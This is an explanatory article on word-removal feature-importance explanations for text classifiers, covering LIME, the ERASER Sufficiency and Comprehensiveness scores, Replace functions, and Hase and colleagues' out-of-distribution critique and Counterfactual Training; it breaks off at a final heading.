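# Feature-importance explanations that remove words, and the out-of-distribution problem

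## How can removing words explain a model's prediction?

A feature-importance explanation marks which parts of an input mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. When the input is text, the parts are usually tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Many methods find the important tokens by removing some, running the model again and measuring how much its prediction changes. Researchers also use this procedure to evaluate existing explanations.

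In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) objected to how the field runs this experiment. They argued that a text with words missing is unlike the model's training data, so the explanations and the scores given to them may partly reflect chance details of the model's training. Understanding the objection requires knowing which tokens are removed, what replaces them and what number the experiment produces.

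### Classifiers, confidence and explanations

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list. For example, a sentiment classifier labels film reviews positive or negative. The classifier outputs a probability for each label, and the probabilities add up to 1. The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence.

The classifiers that Hase and colleagues studied start from BERT or RoBERTa, two language models from the late 2010s. Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews with their verdicts.

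For example, a classifier might label this invented review positive with confidence 0.95: "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving." If each of the ten words counts as one token, an explanation is a row e of ten zeros and ones, with a 1 for each token to keep and a 0 for each token to remove. The explanation that keeps only "superb" and "moving" has ones in the eighth and tenth places and zeros elsewhere. Some methods produce such a row directly, while others give each token a score and the user keeps the highest-scoring few.

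### Creating an explanation: LIME

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 methods that explain models by removing features. Three choices define each method: how it removes features, which model output it tracks, and how it summarizes the results for each feature. *Explaining by Removing* traces the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one respect.

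The simplest version removes one token at a time, and it can miss tokens that do the same job. With "superb" gone from the review, "moving" may hold the confidence up, and the reverse may hold too. Both words would then look unimportant. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, gets round this by removing many tokens together. For a text it works as follows:

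1. Make many copies of the text, and from each copy remove a random number of words at random positions.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the label under study.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that a copy with one word missing counts for more than a copy with most words missing.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word. The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors.
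5. Read off the fitted coefficients as importance scores. A positive coefficient means that the word's presence tends to raise the probability of the label.

LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, so it applies to any kind of classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on one that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the words that LIME ranked highly included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, a pattern that the classifier's accuracy did not reveal.

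The paper also acknowledges that if the classifier's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the original text, there may be no linear model that describes it well. For example, a word may count towards the positive label on its own but against it after "not".

### Scoring an explanation: Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness

An explanation can look sensible to a reader and still misdescribe the model. Researchers usually call an explanation plausible if it agrees with human judgement, and faithful if it accurately describes what the model used to reach its prediction. Asking people whether the highlighted words look right tests only plausibility.

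Removing words can test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. ELI5's *black box text classifiers*, a tutorial for an explanation library, does this with a post about kidney stones. It deletes the words the explanation highlighted, including "kidney", "stones" and "pain", and runs the classifier again. The classifier then gives the medical newsgroup a probability of 0.376, below the 0.414 it gives a newsgroup on Christianity. The tutorial notes that the library created the explanation in much the same way, by deleting words from the post and fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs.

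DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this kind of check into two standard scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven language datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. The scores build on earlier work by Yu and colleagues. Write f(x) for the model's confidence in the label it predicts for the full text x. Write Replace(x, e) for the text that remains after some chosen procedure has removed every token with a 0 in e; Hase and colleagues call this procedure the Replace function and its result a counterfactual input. Then:

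- Sufficiency = f(x) − f(Replace(x, e)), where e keeps only the selected tokens.
- Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(Replace(x, e)), where e keeps everything except the selected tokens.

Both terms refer to the label predicted for the full text, even if the model predicts another label for the reduced text. Low Sufficiency is good because it means that the selected tokens alone nearly reproduce the original confidence. High Comprehensiveness is good because it means that the confidence drops sharply when those tokens are removed.

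In the invented example, suppose the confidence is 0.90 when only "superb" and "moving" remain, and 0.40 when only the other eight words remain. Sufficiency is then 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, both of which are good scores.

These scores apply to only one size of explanation, and a method could do well at two tokens and badly at five. DeYoung and colleagues therefore averaged over selections of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Hase and colleagues dropped the 1% level. They keep 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens for Sufficiency, and 95, 90, 80 and 50% for Comprehensiveness. They call these shares sparsity levels and allow a different explanation at each one. Fractions of a token round up, so the Sufficiency levels for the ten-word review are one, one, two and five tokens. If the confidence were 0.80 with one token, 0.90 with two and 0.94 with five,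 the four scores would be 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.01, and the averaged Sufficiency would be 0.09.

The goal is to minimise Sufficiency and maximise Comprehensiveness. The objective printed in the paper by Hase and colleagues swaps these two directions, but the paper's definitions and results use the correct ones. The paper also reports scores multiplied by 100, so 0.09 appears as 9.

Real scores are less tidy than the invented ones. On the film reviews in ERASER, which average 774 tokens, DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of ranking tokens for one BERT-based classifier:

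| Ranking of tokens | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Agreement with human marks (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.280 |
| Gradient | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.385 |
| Attention weights | 0.097 | 0.129 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.330 | 0.058 | 0.259 |

The gradient ranking orders tokens by how sensitive the output is to small changes in their representations, and the attention ranking uses weights from inside the network. The random ranking provides a baseline for interpreting the scores, which depend on the model as well as the explanation. LIME ranks first on both removal scores, but its agreement with the human marks is barely above chance. *ERASER* leaves open how best to measure faithfulness, and *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that even passages marked by people do not necessarily score well on Sufficiency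 and Comprehensiveness.

Either score can be negative. A negative Sufficiency means the model is more confident with the selected tokens alone than with the whole text. LIME scored −0.154 on ERASER's yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness as widely adopted. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, applied the two scores to five language models with four to eight billion parameters to test whether deleting parts of a network makes its predictions harder to explain. Their study removes words both to create explanations, using LIME and a related method, Kernel SHAP, and to grade them with the two scores.

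Conventions vary, so numbers from different papers are not always comparable. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* reverses the sign of Sufficiency so that higher is better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts both scores to generated text and treats high Sufficiency and low Comprehensiveness as better, the opposite of the ERASER convention. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) ignores confidence and counts how often the predicted label changes.

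### Five ways to remove a token

The formulas don't specify what Replace does. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list what a feature's absence means among the choices that an explanation method has to make, often without stating them. An ordinary text classifier has no way to mark a word as unknown. It computes an answer from whatever sequence it receives, so the explanation method has to specify which sequence to give it when a word is removed.

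Hase and colleagues compared five Replace functions. Four of them turn the invented review, minus "superb" and "moving", into the following inputs:

| Replace function | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| MASK token | The plot drags but the acting is MASK and MASK |
| Slice Out | The plot drags but the acting is and |
| Zero vector | The plot drags but the acting is 0 and 0 |
| Attention mask | The plot drags but the acting is (superb) and (moving), with the bracketed words cut off from the rest |

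The MASK token is a placeholder from BERT's pretraining, in which the model learns to predict hidden words. Slice Out deletes the tokens, so later tokens move up. Here, "and" moves from ninth to eighth. This shift can affect the output because these models also encode each token's position.

The zero vector Replace function works one step later, after the language model has converted every token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. It sets every number in each removed token's embedding to zero, and the sequence keeps its length.

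The attention mask acts later still, in the attention layers of models such as BERT. There, the network updates each token's representation with a weighted mix of the representations of all tokens, and the weights add up to 1. The mask sets the weights on removed tokens to zero and rescales the others so they still add up to 1. "Superb" and "moving" remain in the sequence, but nothing from them reaches the other words, and "and" stays in ninth place. Attention masks already existed, as *TLM* (2023) explains, to let a network ignore the padding tokens that bring texts in a batch to equal length, or to keep a text-generating model from using words that come later. Hase and colleagues used them as a Replace function, including with LIME, which commonly deletes words outright.

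The fifth function, Marginalize, fills the gaps with other words. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed it for text. A language model estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to stand in the gap. The classifier then runs on the filled-in versions, and the result is the average of its outputs, weighted by those likelihoods:

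p(label | text without the token) = sum over candidates of p(label | text with the candidate) × p(candidate | rest of the text)

Their example is the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", with the second comma removed. The predicted label has a probability of 0.977 with "a" in the gap and 0.457 with "not". But the language model assigns "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it barely affects the average. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so Kim and colleagues saved time by skipping candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001. Hase and colleagues instead drew ten random fillings per text, but Marginalize still took over ten times as long as the other functions.

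### Why such inputs are usually out-of-distribution

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if it does not come from the distribution of the model's training data. For a fine-tuned model, Hase and colleagues use the fine-tuning data as the reference. A review from the same website as the training reviews is in-distribution even if the model has never processed it. "The plot drags but the acting is and" is OOD because people do not write reviews like that.

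Each Replace function makes inputs unlike the training data in its own way. Slice Out produces broken sentences. Zeroing a word's embedding produces a vector that matches no word in the vocabulary. The attention mask normally covers padding, but here it hides words in the middle of a sentence. The model sees the MASK token in pretraining, but *BERT* (2018) notes that the token never appears during fine-tuning. Even in pretraining, MASK replaces only 12% of tokens, because BERT selects 15% for prediction and masks 80% of those. A Sufficiency test at the 5% level replaces about 95% of an input's tokens with MASK.

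Kim and colleagues designed Marginalize to keep the input close to ordinary text, and it comes closer than the other methods. It depends on a language model that has learned to fill a few gaps in an otherwise complete sentence. They stopped their evaluation after replacing 20% of the tokens because the fillings can get worse beyond that, but Sufficiency requires removing at least half of the text at every sparsity level.

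## Why does it matter that the model never saw such inputs?

The concern is older than the paper by Hase and colleagues and comes from work on images. An image classifier may get a picture wrong after someone removes the supposedly important pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) gives two possible reasons. The pixels may have held information that the classifier needed, or the altered picture may be too unlike the training data for the classifier to handle.

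Researchers have measured how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a model's accuracy. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached 76.68% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new ResNet-50 networks from scratch on pictures altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of the information a network needs, and the original network failed mainly because the altered pictures were unfamiliar.

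Hooker and colleagues showed how this can mislead in a test on artificial data. Each example had 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. Accuracy still fell quickly, so a completely wrong ranking of importance looked like a good one. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

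Hooker et al. acknowledged that retraining has a drawback, because the retrained network is not the one whose predictions someone wanted to explain. Their procedure, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), also evaluates an explanation method over a whole dataset, so it can't evaluate the explanation of a single prediction.

### The argument from social misalignment

Hase and colleagues thought this complaint was too weak as it stood. If someone replaces some of the tokens in a text and a trained model's confidence changes, the replacement must be the cause, because nothing else changed. One can ask what the model would have predicted if such inputs had been familiar, but that would be a different model, trained on different data. The ImageNet experiment does compare different networks.

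They therefore based their objection on what people take an explanation to mean. The argument runs as follows:

1. People expect an importance explanation to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a label.
2. A trained model's outputs also depend on the model prior, meaning the tendencies it has from its design and starting weights, and on the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples and the starting weights of any new layers.
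3. On inputs like the training data, these factors have some effect, but the data constrain the outputs. On OOD inputs the model had no data to learn from, so the prior and the seed have more influence.
4. Explanations that remove words depend on outputs for OOD inputs. They therefore partly reflect the prior and the seed, which people do not expect.

They call the result social misalignment, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. That paper concerns classifiers in which a selector picks words from the text and a predictor receives only those words. The selector could choose the label itself and encode it in the position of the words it picks, taking them from the start of the text for one label and from the end for another. A reader will still assume that the selected words are the evidence for the label.

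To check whether the positions carry such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model to guess the classifier's decision from the positions alone. On news articles with four possible topics, it was right 35 to 42% of the time for three such classifiers, compared with 25% by chance. They noted that the predictors might use this signal, but that the result does not prove they do.

Such an explanation would be faithful in the usual sense, because the selected words are the predictor's only input. It would still mislead readers, because it doesn't convey information in the way they assume. Hase and colleagues can therefore accept that a change in confidence is real and still object to how people will interpret it.

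The same argument applies to Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness, so both scores can shift with the prior and the seed. A high Comprehensiveness score doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation found the words the model learned to rely on.

### A one-word example

Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Replacing the word with MASK always produces the same input, so every explanation depends on the model's output for that input. But MASK never appears in the dictionary, so the model cannot have learned from the dictionary how to classify it.

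Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose two models differ only in their seed. Both call "good" positive and "awful" negative, each with confidence 0.95, but they give MASK different probabilities of being positive:

| | MASK is positive | Comprehensiveness for "good" | Comprehensiveness for "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 0.50 | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 |
| Seed B | 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |

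The models agree on both dictionary words, but "good" looks important under one seed and almost irrelevant under the other. The average over the two words is 0.45 for both seeds, so a score averaged over a balanced dataset can hide a large effect on individual explanations.

Suppose training had included a masked copy of every word with the word's own label. If half the dictionary is positive, MASK appears equally often with each label, and the training error is lowest when the model gives it 0.50. Both seeds would move towards that value, and both would give "good" a Comprehensiveness near 0.45. If 80% of the dictionary were positive, the model's output for MASK would move towards 0.80, and "good" would score about 0.15 under either seed. That score is also low, but it would reflect the data. Hase and colleagues propose a remedy, Counterfactual Training, that extends this idea to longer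 texts.

The example is extreme because masking removes every word. In a real review, the remaining words also affect the output, so the seed may matter much less.

### Is the response to a masked text a fact about the model?

One objection is that a model's response to a masked text is as real as its response to any other text. The model with seed B does give MASK a probability of 0.90, so an explanation that depends on this number describes something the model does.

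*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a causal analysis that supports part of this objection. It discusses Shapley values, which score a feature by its average contribution to the output as features are added in every possible order. The calculation needs an output when only some features are known, so it averages over possible values of the rest. Those values can come from their distribution given the known features, or from their overall distribution, ignoring the known features.

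Janzing and colleagues argue for filling in removed features from their overall distribution. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding features are related in the outside world. Setting one input by hand doesn't change the others, so the known values should not influence how the method fills in the rest. The Marginalize function of Kim and colleagues instead favours words that fit the surrounding text.

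Their simplest example is a program with two inputs that returns the first and ignores the second: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 half the time. Take the case where both are 1:

- If the method fills in values that fit the known feature, learning that x₂ is 1 implies that x₁ is 1 as well. The expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. Adding x₂ first therefore contributes 1/2, adding it after x₁ contributes 0, and its Shapley value is 1/4, even though the program ignores it.
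- If the method draws values from the overall distribution, learning x₂ changes nothing, and its Shapley value is 0.

The second result is correct for this program, but it requires running the program on unequal inputs, which never occur in the data. So Janzing and colleagues accept some inputs outside the data distribution. They do not discuss MASK tokens or text, and their method fills gaps with real feature values, so their argument does not specifically justify masking.

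They also assume that the program is fixed, and leave out how it came to respond as it does. A neural network trained on data where the two inputs are always equal could learn to use the first, the second or a mixture, since all of these fit the data perfectly, and the random seed could determine which it learns. Testing the network on unequal inputs would then correctly show which inputs it uses, but that would be an accident of training.

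The objection doesn't refute Hase and colleagues, because they accept the causal fact, but it does show that the right test depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what a model learned from its data has reason to avoid OOD inputs, but someone auditing one particular model also needs to explain its accidental behavior. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) take the auditor's side and argue that a check before deployment should test the unmodified model.

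The claim about what people expect also lacks direct support, because Hase and colleagues did not survey users. They describe what a typical person would expect after hearing that these explanations identify "important" features, and they acknowledge that expectations may differ between groups. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise say that expectations depend heavily on the task and the use.

### How much does the seed change an explanation?

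Hase and colleagues trained ten models per dataset with different seeds and used them to put confidence intervals around average scores. Those intervals combine variation between seeds with variation between texts. The researchers did not compare the words selected for the same text under two seeds, so they did not directly measure how much explanations vary with the seed.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers above the pretrained language model. For texts to which both classifiers gave the same label, they took the top quarter of tokens from each explanation and divided the number of tokens in both selections by the number in either. Two selections of five tokens with four in common would score 4/6,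 or 67%.

Kernel SHAP, which removes words, averaged 65% (range 50 to 75%) across four datasets and four language models. Two random selections would score about 14%. But plain gradients, which are calculated on the complete text, averaged 68%, so the explanations varied about as much when the method removed nothing. Zafar and colleagues suggested OOD inputs and redundant words as possible causes of the variation, but tested neither.

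Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, also found that the training seed affects explanations, using a method that doesn't remove words. The method, layer-wise relevance propagation, traces a prediction back through the network to the tokens. They fine-tuned 200 models per task with different seeds and compared those with equivalent accuracy. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) had used a similar approach for a classifier of French news articles.

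In one task, "John" marked one class of sentences and "James" the other, and explanations hardly varied between models trained with different seeds. In another, "John" still marked one class, but a random word replaced "James" in the other. For that second class, the correlation between one model's explanation and the average of the others fell to about 0.7. The seed had more influence when the text contained no clear evidence, even though these were ordinary inputs for the models.

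Both studies confirm that the seed affects explanations, but they also show that OOD inputs are not the only cause. Training on masked texts could remove only part of the effect, and Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee eliminating it. Neither study measured whether the seed matters more on masked texts than on complete ones, although the argument depends on that comparison.

### Inflated scores

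The behaviour of a model on masked texts can be almost independent of its behaviour on complete ones. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, demonstrated this by building a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper includes a detector that recognises whether an input is a complete text, the selected words alone or the text without them. It then acts accordingly:

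- For a complete text, it passes on the classifier's usual output.
- For the selected words alone, it reports a confidence of 1 in the original label.
- For the text without the selected words, it reports a confidence of 0 in that label.

The wrapper raised Comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 on ERASER's film reviews when attention weights selected the top 10% of tokens. Predictions and explanations on complete reviews did not change, and the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4. Even for randomly chosen tokens, Comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 without the wrapper. Sufficiency improved less because the classifier was already confident when given only the selected words.

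This manipulation shows that good performance on complete texts does little to constrain the scores, because the scores also depend on inputs that the model never receives in normal use. Because the manipulation was deliberate, it does not show how far off ordinary scores are.

Training on masked texts does not prevent every kind of manipulation. EVAL-X scores the selected words with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts, but Hsia and colleagues obtained optimal scores from it with selections that encode the label. For example, a selector could pick a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones, much like the hidden signals that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

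### Does the verdict depend on how words are removed?

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: short film reviews, long film reviews, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest. In one test they deleted the rest, and in another they replaced it with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding those known to give away a label.

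They then measured how much of the original prediction remained and repeated the test with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beat. An explanation no better than random selection would score about 50%, and they treated a rate above 55% as evidence of faithfulness.

In one illustration, an explanation of "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" keeps "gorgeous" and "seductive". It wins 92% of the time with deletion but 68% with replacement, where the model receives "gorgeous a seductive an". The replaced text keeps its length but is hardly natural English, so this compares two kinds of unusual input.

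When attention weights were the explanation, switching from deleting words to replacing them moved the win rate across the 55% line in five of 28 comparisons (seven models on four tasks). The largest gap was 44 percentage points, for Llama 3.2 on the sentence-pair task, where the rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. Qwen 2.5's rate on the same task barely changed, from 77.3% to 77.5%. On long film reviews, replacement gave most models the higher rate.

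They also found that explanations, this time including gradient explanations, did worse than random tokens under deletion in 18 of 56 configurations, 14 of which used gradients. Half of the 18 win rates were between 45 and 50%, so many of these explanations were close to useless rather than strongly misleading. Raw scores would not show this without a comparison to random tokens.

The same study shows how raw scores can mislead. In a separate test that removed steps of written reasoning, raw Comprehensiveness and the win rate disagreed in 44% of 120 configurations. In 92% of those disagreements, only the raw score was favourable. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on short film reviews, Comprehensiveness was 0.86, yet the explanation beat only 20% of random selections. Removing almost anything lowered the model's confidence, which is the problem Hooker and colleagues described for images.

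These results support the claim that the choice of Replace function affects the verdict, although 23 of the 28 attention verdicts did not change. They do not show that the prior or the seed is responsible, because Basu and Chakraborty did not compare copies of a model trained with different seeds. Replacement tokens can also introduce competing evidence.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) raise a further difficulty in *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper on models' explanations of their own answers. They argue that a large language model answering a prompt may disregard the text and answer from knowledge stored during training. It may still predict a sentiment after someone removes every word that expresses one. They conclude that masking tests are unreliable for these models.

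They also grant that an unchanged prediction can be evidence against an explanation. If the model never used the highlighted words, low Comprehensiveness is the correct result. The test fails when a model uses the words if they are present but relies on stored knowledge if they are missing. An accurate explanation would then receive a low score, and readers could not tell why from the score alone.

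## Does training on randomly masked inputs correct the problem?

Hase and colleagues propose a remedy called Counterfactual Training (CT), which brings masked texts into the model's training distribution by including them in fine-tuning. A Standard model is fine-tuned the usual way, on complete texts only.

### How Counterfactual Training works

For each batch of training texts, the procedure is:

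1. Copy every text in the batch.
2. For each copy, pick a share of tokens to keep, at random from 5, 10, 20 and 50%.
3. Choose that many tokens at random and remove the others with a Replace function.
4. Give the copy the same label as the original.
5. Update the model on the originals and the copies together, which doubles the size of the batch.

A copy of the invented film review that keeps only "The" and "but" is still labelled positive, although nothing left in it is positive. Hase and colleagues defend keeping the label by arguing that an ideal model would treat the gaps as missing evidence and predict from what remains. If 60% of the copies with only those two words come from positive reviews, training moves the model's output for them towards 0.60, a fair estimate given how little is left. The same happened for MASK in the one-word example.

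Random removal is a substitute for the removals that explanation methods make. To match the test conditions exactly, training would have to include the inputs those methods produce, and generating them could multiply the number of model runs by up to 1,000. To reduce the computation, Hase and colleagues used real explanations only in the last pass through the data. This still took a lot of computation, and the explanations could change with every update to the model. The scores were sometimes close to those of Standard models, which suggested that this training had made the model less robust than random masks do.

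Training on randomly masked inputs is an imperfect correction for two reasons. First, a text of 100 tokens has about 75 million possible selections of five, so the model will almost never have trained on the five that an explanation picks. It has to generalise from random selections to carefully chosen ones. Second, the masked training copies keep 5 to 50% of their tokens. The inputs used to compute Sufficiency keep the same share, but those used for Comprehensiveness keep 50 to 95%, so they match the training copies only at the 50% level.

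### Accuracy on texts with missing words

To find out how unfamiliar masked texts are, Hase and colleagues removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with ten seeds each on two datasets: SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and SST-2, where it classifies the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. Losing information also lowers accuracy, but every Replace function removed the same share of tokens at random, so the researchers attributed differences between functions to how OOD the resulting inputs were.

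On Standard models, the attention mask and the MASK token did best. The largest gap between the better of the two and the third-best function was 5.48 percentage points, for RoBERTa on SNLI. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than MASK tokens for BERT on SST-2, and Marginalize regularly trailed the best function by more than ten points.

Marginalize's poor result is surprising, since it produces the most natural-looking text. The test may explain part of the gap. For the other functions, the researchers masked each text in ten random ways and took the majority prediction, but they used only one mask per text for Marginalize because it was so slow. The words it fills in can also be misleading, which would lower accuracy even if the text looked ordinary. Accuracy is therefore a weak measure of how out-of-distribution its text is.

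Hase and colleagues then applied CT to BERT on SNLI, with every function except Marginalize. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between functions almost disappeared. The main remaining difference was 2.23 points between the attention mask and zero vectors, when 80% of the tokens were removed. They therefore recommend the attention mask or MASK token for Standard models, and either of those or Slice Out for CT models.

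The 22.9 points show that a model can learn to classify texts with random gaps. The test also used random gaps, so it can't show how CT models handle texts when an explanation method chooses which words to remove.

### How the scores change

The next table compares Standard and CT models on six datasets, using BERT with the attention mask. The explanations come from random search, which tries many random selections of tokens and keeps the best-scoring one. Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness are multiplied by 100, and each cell gives the Standard value followed by the CT value.

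| Dataset | Accuracy on complete texts (%) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 → 85.08 | −1.54 → 15.38 | 87.36 → 84.63 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 → 73.76 | −0.58 → −2.51 | 55.78 → 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 → 57.35 | −17.05 → −12.69 | 42.81 → 26.48 |
| FEVER | 89.66 → 89.72 | −1.51 → −1.24 | 32.47 → 18.84 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 → 67.76 | −7.42 → −5.97 | 35.29 → 22.19 |
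| SST-2 | 92.89 → 92.43 | −0.91 → 2.70 | 56.11 → 48.98 |

CT lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. Comprehensiveness got worse on all six datasets, including by 24.16 points on BoolQ. Sufficiency worsened by 16.92 points on SNLI but changed by less than five points on the other datasets, with a slight improvement on BoolQ.

Hase and colleagues think the Standard scores are better because the inputs are OOD. They argue that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find some selection of tokens that sends the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. A method that tries hundreds of selections has a good chance of finding one.

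Integrated Gradients, unlike some other methods, did better on SNLI under CT. It adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input, here a row of MASK tokens, to the real text. Its Sufficiency fell from 43.76 to 32.91 and its Comprehensiveness rose from 34.01 to 43.22, both of which are improvements.

Since methods' scores shift by different amounts, the way a model is trained can change which method ranks higher. Anchors looks for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. On SNLI, it had better Sufficiency than LIME for Standard models (11.93 against 20.00), but LIME was better for CT models (27.08 against 30.96). The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. On BoolQ, LIME had the better Sufficiency for both kinds of model, so the order does not always reverse.

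### A different model

The main objection is that CT produces a different model, so a score may change because the model behaves differently. Suppose a Standard model relies almost entirely on "superb" to classify the invented review. During CT the review often appears without that word, and the model learns to use "moving" as well. Removing "superb" now lowers the model's confidence only slightly, so Comprehensiveness falls. The lower score would accurately describe the new model, but it would not show that the old score was inflated.

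Hase and colleagues made the same point against earlier work, and it also limits their own comparison. The 24.16-point drop on BoolQ could come from less distortion, from a model that spreads its reliance over more words, or both, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

The reported confidence intervals are at best weak, indirect evidence that CT reduces the influence of the seed. If it does, scores should vary less between the ten models. For random search, the intervals around Comprehensiveness are narrower for CT models on all six datasets; on MultiRC the margin shrinks from 4.59 to 1.81. But the intervals around Sufficiency are wider on five of the six. Both sets of intervals also include variation between texts, and lower Comprehensiveness scores leave less room for variation.

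In the paper's supplement, Hase and colleagues consider why anyone should prefer CT models if they are harder to explain. They reply that the ease of explaining standard models is misleading, because it comes from unintended behaviour on OOD inputs. In their view, the only reason to prefer either kind of model is that explanations of CT models better reflect what the model learned from data. This reply is reasonable for a developer who has yet to train a model and can accept a small loss of accuracy, because the explanations will then describe the model that people use. CT doesn't help an auditor explain a model already in use, because the auditor would be examining a replacement.

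CT still has an advantage over ROAR and EVAL-X, which score explanations with a different model from the one that made the predictions. CT uses the same model for both and, unlike ROAR, can score the explanation of a single text. Hase and colleagues note that Vafa and colleagues independently developed an equivalent procedure at about the same time.

### Masking at every rate

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, closed some of the gaps in CT. For half the texts in each batch, they drew a masking rate from 0 to 100% and masked that share of the tokens, and they left the other half complete. This range covers both the light removal in Comprehensiveness tests and the heavy removal in Sufficiency tests.

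They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets, with five seeds each, and found that performance on complete texts generally did not fall. The exceptions were two synthetic reasoning tasks, on which the larger model trained unstably in up to three of five runs. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data.

A simple check tested models on texts with every word masked. Only the text's length is left, so a sensible model should do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while models with masked fine-tuning matched it.

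Madsen and colleagues also tested directly whether masked texts were OOD, using a method from computer vision called MaSF. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on validation texts, masked at random as in training, and record how the values inside the network are distributed.
2. Run it on a new masked text and calculate how unusual each internal value is.
3. Combine the results into one p-value. A low p-value is evidence that the text is OOD.

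They applied the test to texts that explanation methods had masked, which Hase and colleagues' robustness experiment did not cover. Only masked fine-tuning kept these texts consistently in-distribution. Ordinary fine-tuning also did fairly well on BoolQ, and the researchers suggest that BoolQ's training set may have been too small for fine-tuning to erase what the model had learned about MASK in pretraining.

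A high p-value means only that the test found no evidence that an input is out-of-distribution, not that the input is in-distribution. Explanations can also depend on the seed even when the input is familiar, as Zafar and colleagues found with gradients on complete texts. The test therefore supports the claim that this kind of training makes masked inputs familiar, but it doesn't show how much seed dependence remains.

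The same study compared explanation methods by masking the highest-ranked tokens in steps and measuring how much faster performance fell than with random masking. Higher scores are better. On SST-2, leave-one-out, which masks one token at a time, scored 51.6, and Integrated Gradients scored 31.8. On one of the synthetic tasks, they scored almost the same, at 40.2 and 40.3. Madsen and colleagues attribute the strong results of methods that mask tokens to masked fine-tuning. They did not test the same methods on ordinarily fine-tuned models, because they consider the score invalid there. The score may also favour methods that mask tokens because it is itself based on masking.

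### Removing fewer tokens at test time

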